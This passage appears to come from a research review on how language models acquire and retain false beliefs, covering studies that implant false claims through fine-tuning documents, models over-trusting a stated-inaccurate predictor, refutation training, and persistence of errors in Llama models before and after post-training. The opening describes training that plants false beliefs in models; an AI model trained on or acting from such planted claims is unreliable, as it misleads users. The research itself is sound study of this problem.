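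For all but the most implausible claims, the models learned the claim and not the denial. The main exception was training on conversations with instructions to pretend that a claim was true, which didn't implant the claim. At the top of a document, the same kind of instruction reduced belief in the claims but didn't always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on these conversations changes how the model plays a role but not its usual character. Their explanation fits the results, though they didn't look inside the model for separate roles.

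Models can also fail to discount a source when no training is involved. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with the answer of a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. With four options, and a predictor that is equally likely to make each possible mistake, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by:

3*r* / (1 − *r*)

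Here *r* is the predictor's accuracy. At 25%, the result is 1, so the suggestion should make no difference. At 5%, the odds of the suggested answer should fall to about a sixth of their original value, and at 0%, the model should rule out that answer. Both models instead moved substantially towards the suggested answer, even when the stated accuracy was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%, so the problem wasn't just that they adjusted too little for a bad source. Mentioning an answer seems to make it more likely, regardless of the source's stated accuracy.

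Raza and colleagues had more success with labelled falsehoods because they trained the models to respond to each one with a correction. Slocum and colleagues' models learned to produce the false claim as part of the documents they were trained on. This may be the most important difference between the studies, though they also differed in the number of claims, the amount of text and the tests.

Raza and colleagues' examples resemble the refutation texts used in research on people, because each one pairs a mistake with a correction. Slocum and colleagues' documents are closer to a persuasive leaflet with a warning printed at the top, and people might well remember the leaflet and forget the warning. Slocum and colleagues' results therefore don't show that models handle denials worse than people do. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on thousands of varied refutations of one myth,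 each with a full explanation, and then test whether the model still accepts claims that follow from the myth.

Even a successful refutation may leave the old idea in place. In people, slower answers suggest that an old intuition has survived. A one-word answer from a model has no direct equivalent of hesitation, but researchers could compare the probabilities the model gives to the right answer, the myth and other wrong answers. If the myth were still much more probable than the other wrong answers after the correction, that would suggest the model had suppressed it rather than lost it, although the myth might also just sound more plausible than the others.

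### The same errors before and after post-training

General post-training isn't designed to correct particular mistakes, but it can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* includes three Llama models, both before and after post-training. On the medical questions of Med-HALT, with the answer options shuffled 20 times, the results differed sharply between models. Each arrow in the table goes from the pretrained version to the post-trained one, and the last column follows from the other two.

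| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which the answer ever changed | Errors that never changed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% → 34% | 62% → 70% | 6% → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38% → 35% | 58% → 61% | 7% → 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% → 35% | 48% → 31% | 19% → 53% |

Llama-3-8B became less accurate but much more consistent after post-training, which probably turned some of its varying errors into repeated ones. This is uncertain because the last column gives only minimum figures, so the pretrained model may have had more persistent errors than shown. The two Llama 2 models changed their answers more often after post-training, so post-training doesn't always make answers more consistent.

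The other benchmarks support this. On five of the six with results for all three pairs, Llama-3-8B changed its answers less often after post-training. The two Llama 2 models changed theirs more often in 9 of 12 comparisons. Post-training methods may have improved between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but two generations from one company are too few to establish a trend.

On *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions about popular myths, post-training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 29% to 39%, but the remaining errors were about as persistent as before. At least 72% of them never changed, compared with at least 74% before post-training.

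A model's errors can become more consistent without its false beliefs becoming firmer. A model that tends to pick the first option will change its answer whenever someone shuffles the options. If post-training weakens that habit, its answers will become more consistent even though it has learned nothing new about medicine. Post-training could also widen the gap between the model's top-scoring answer and the others, so that shuffling no longer changes which one the model picks.

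One question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. The pretrained Llama-3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The post-trained version chose tetracycline every time, even though it has known risks in pregnancy that amoxicillin, another option, doesn't have. *Rethinking Hallucinations* uses the two versions to illustrate how changing answers can confuse users and erode their trust, while a repeated wrong answer spreads misinformation.

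A model that recommends tetracycline to a pregnant patient with Lyme disease may have learned a true rule and applied it to a patient it doesn't fit, because doctors often treat Lyme disease with drugs from the tetracycline family when the patient isn't pregnant. The error would then reflect fragmented knowledge rather than a misconception, and training the model to stop recommending tetracycline for Lyme disease would be the wrong correction. The model would need to learn the exception for pregnancy, and a good test would check that it still recommends the usual drugs for patients who aren't pregnant.
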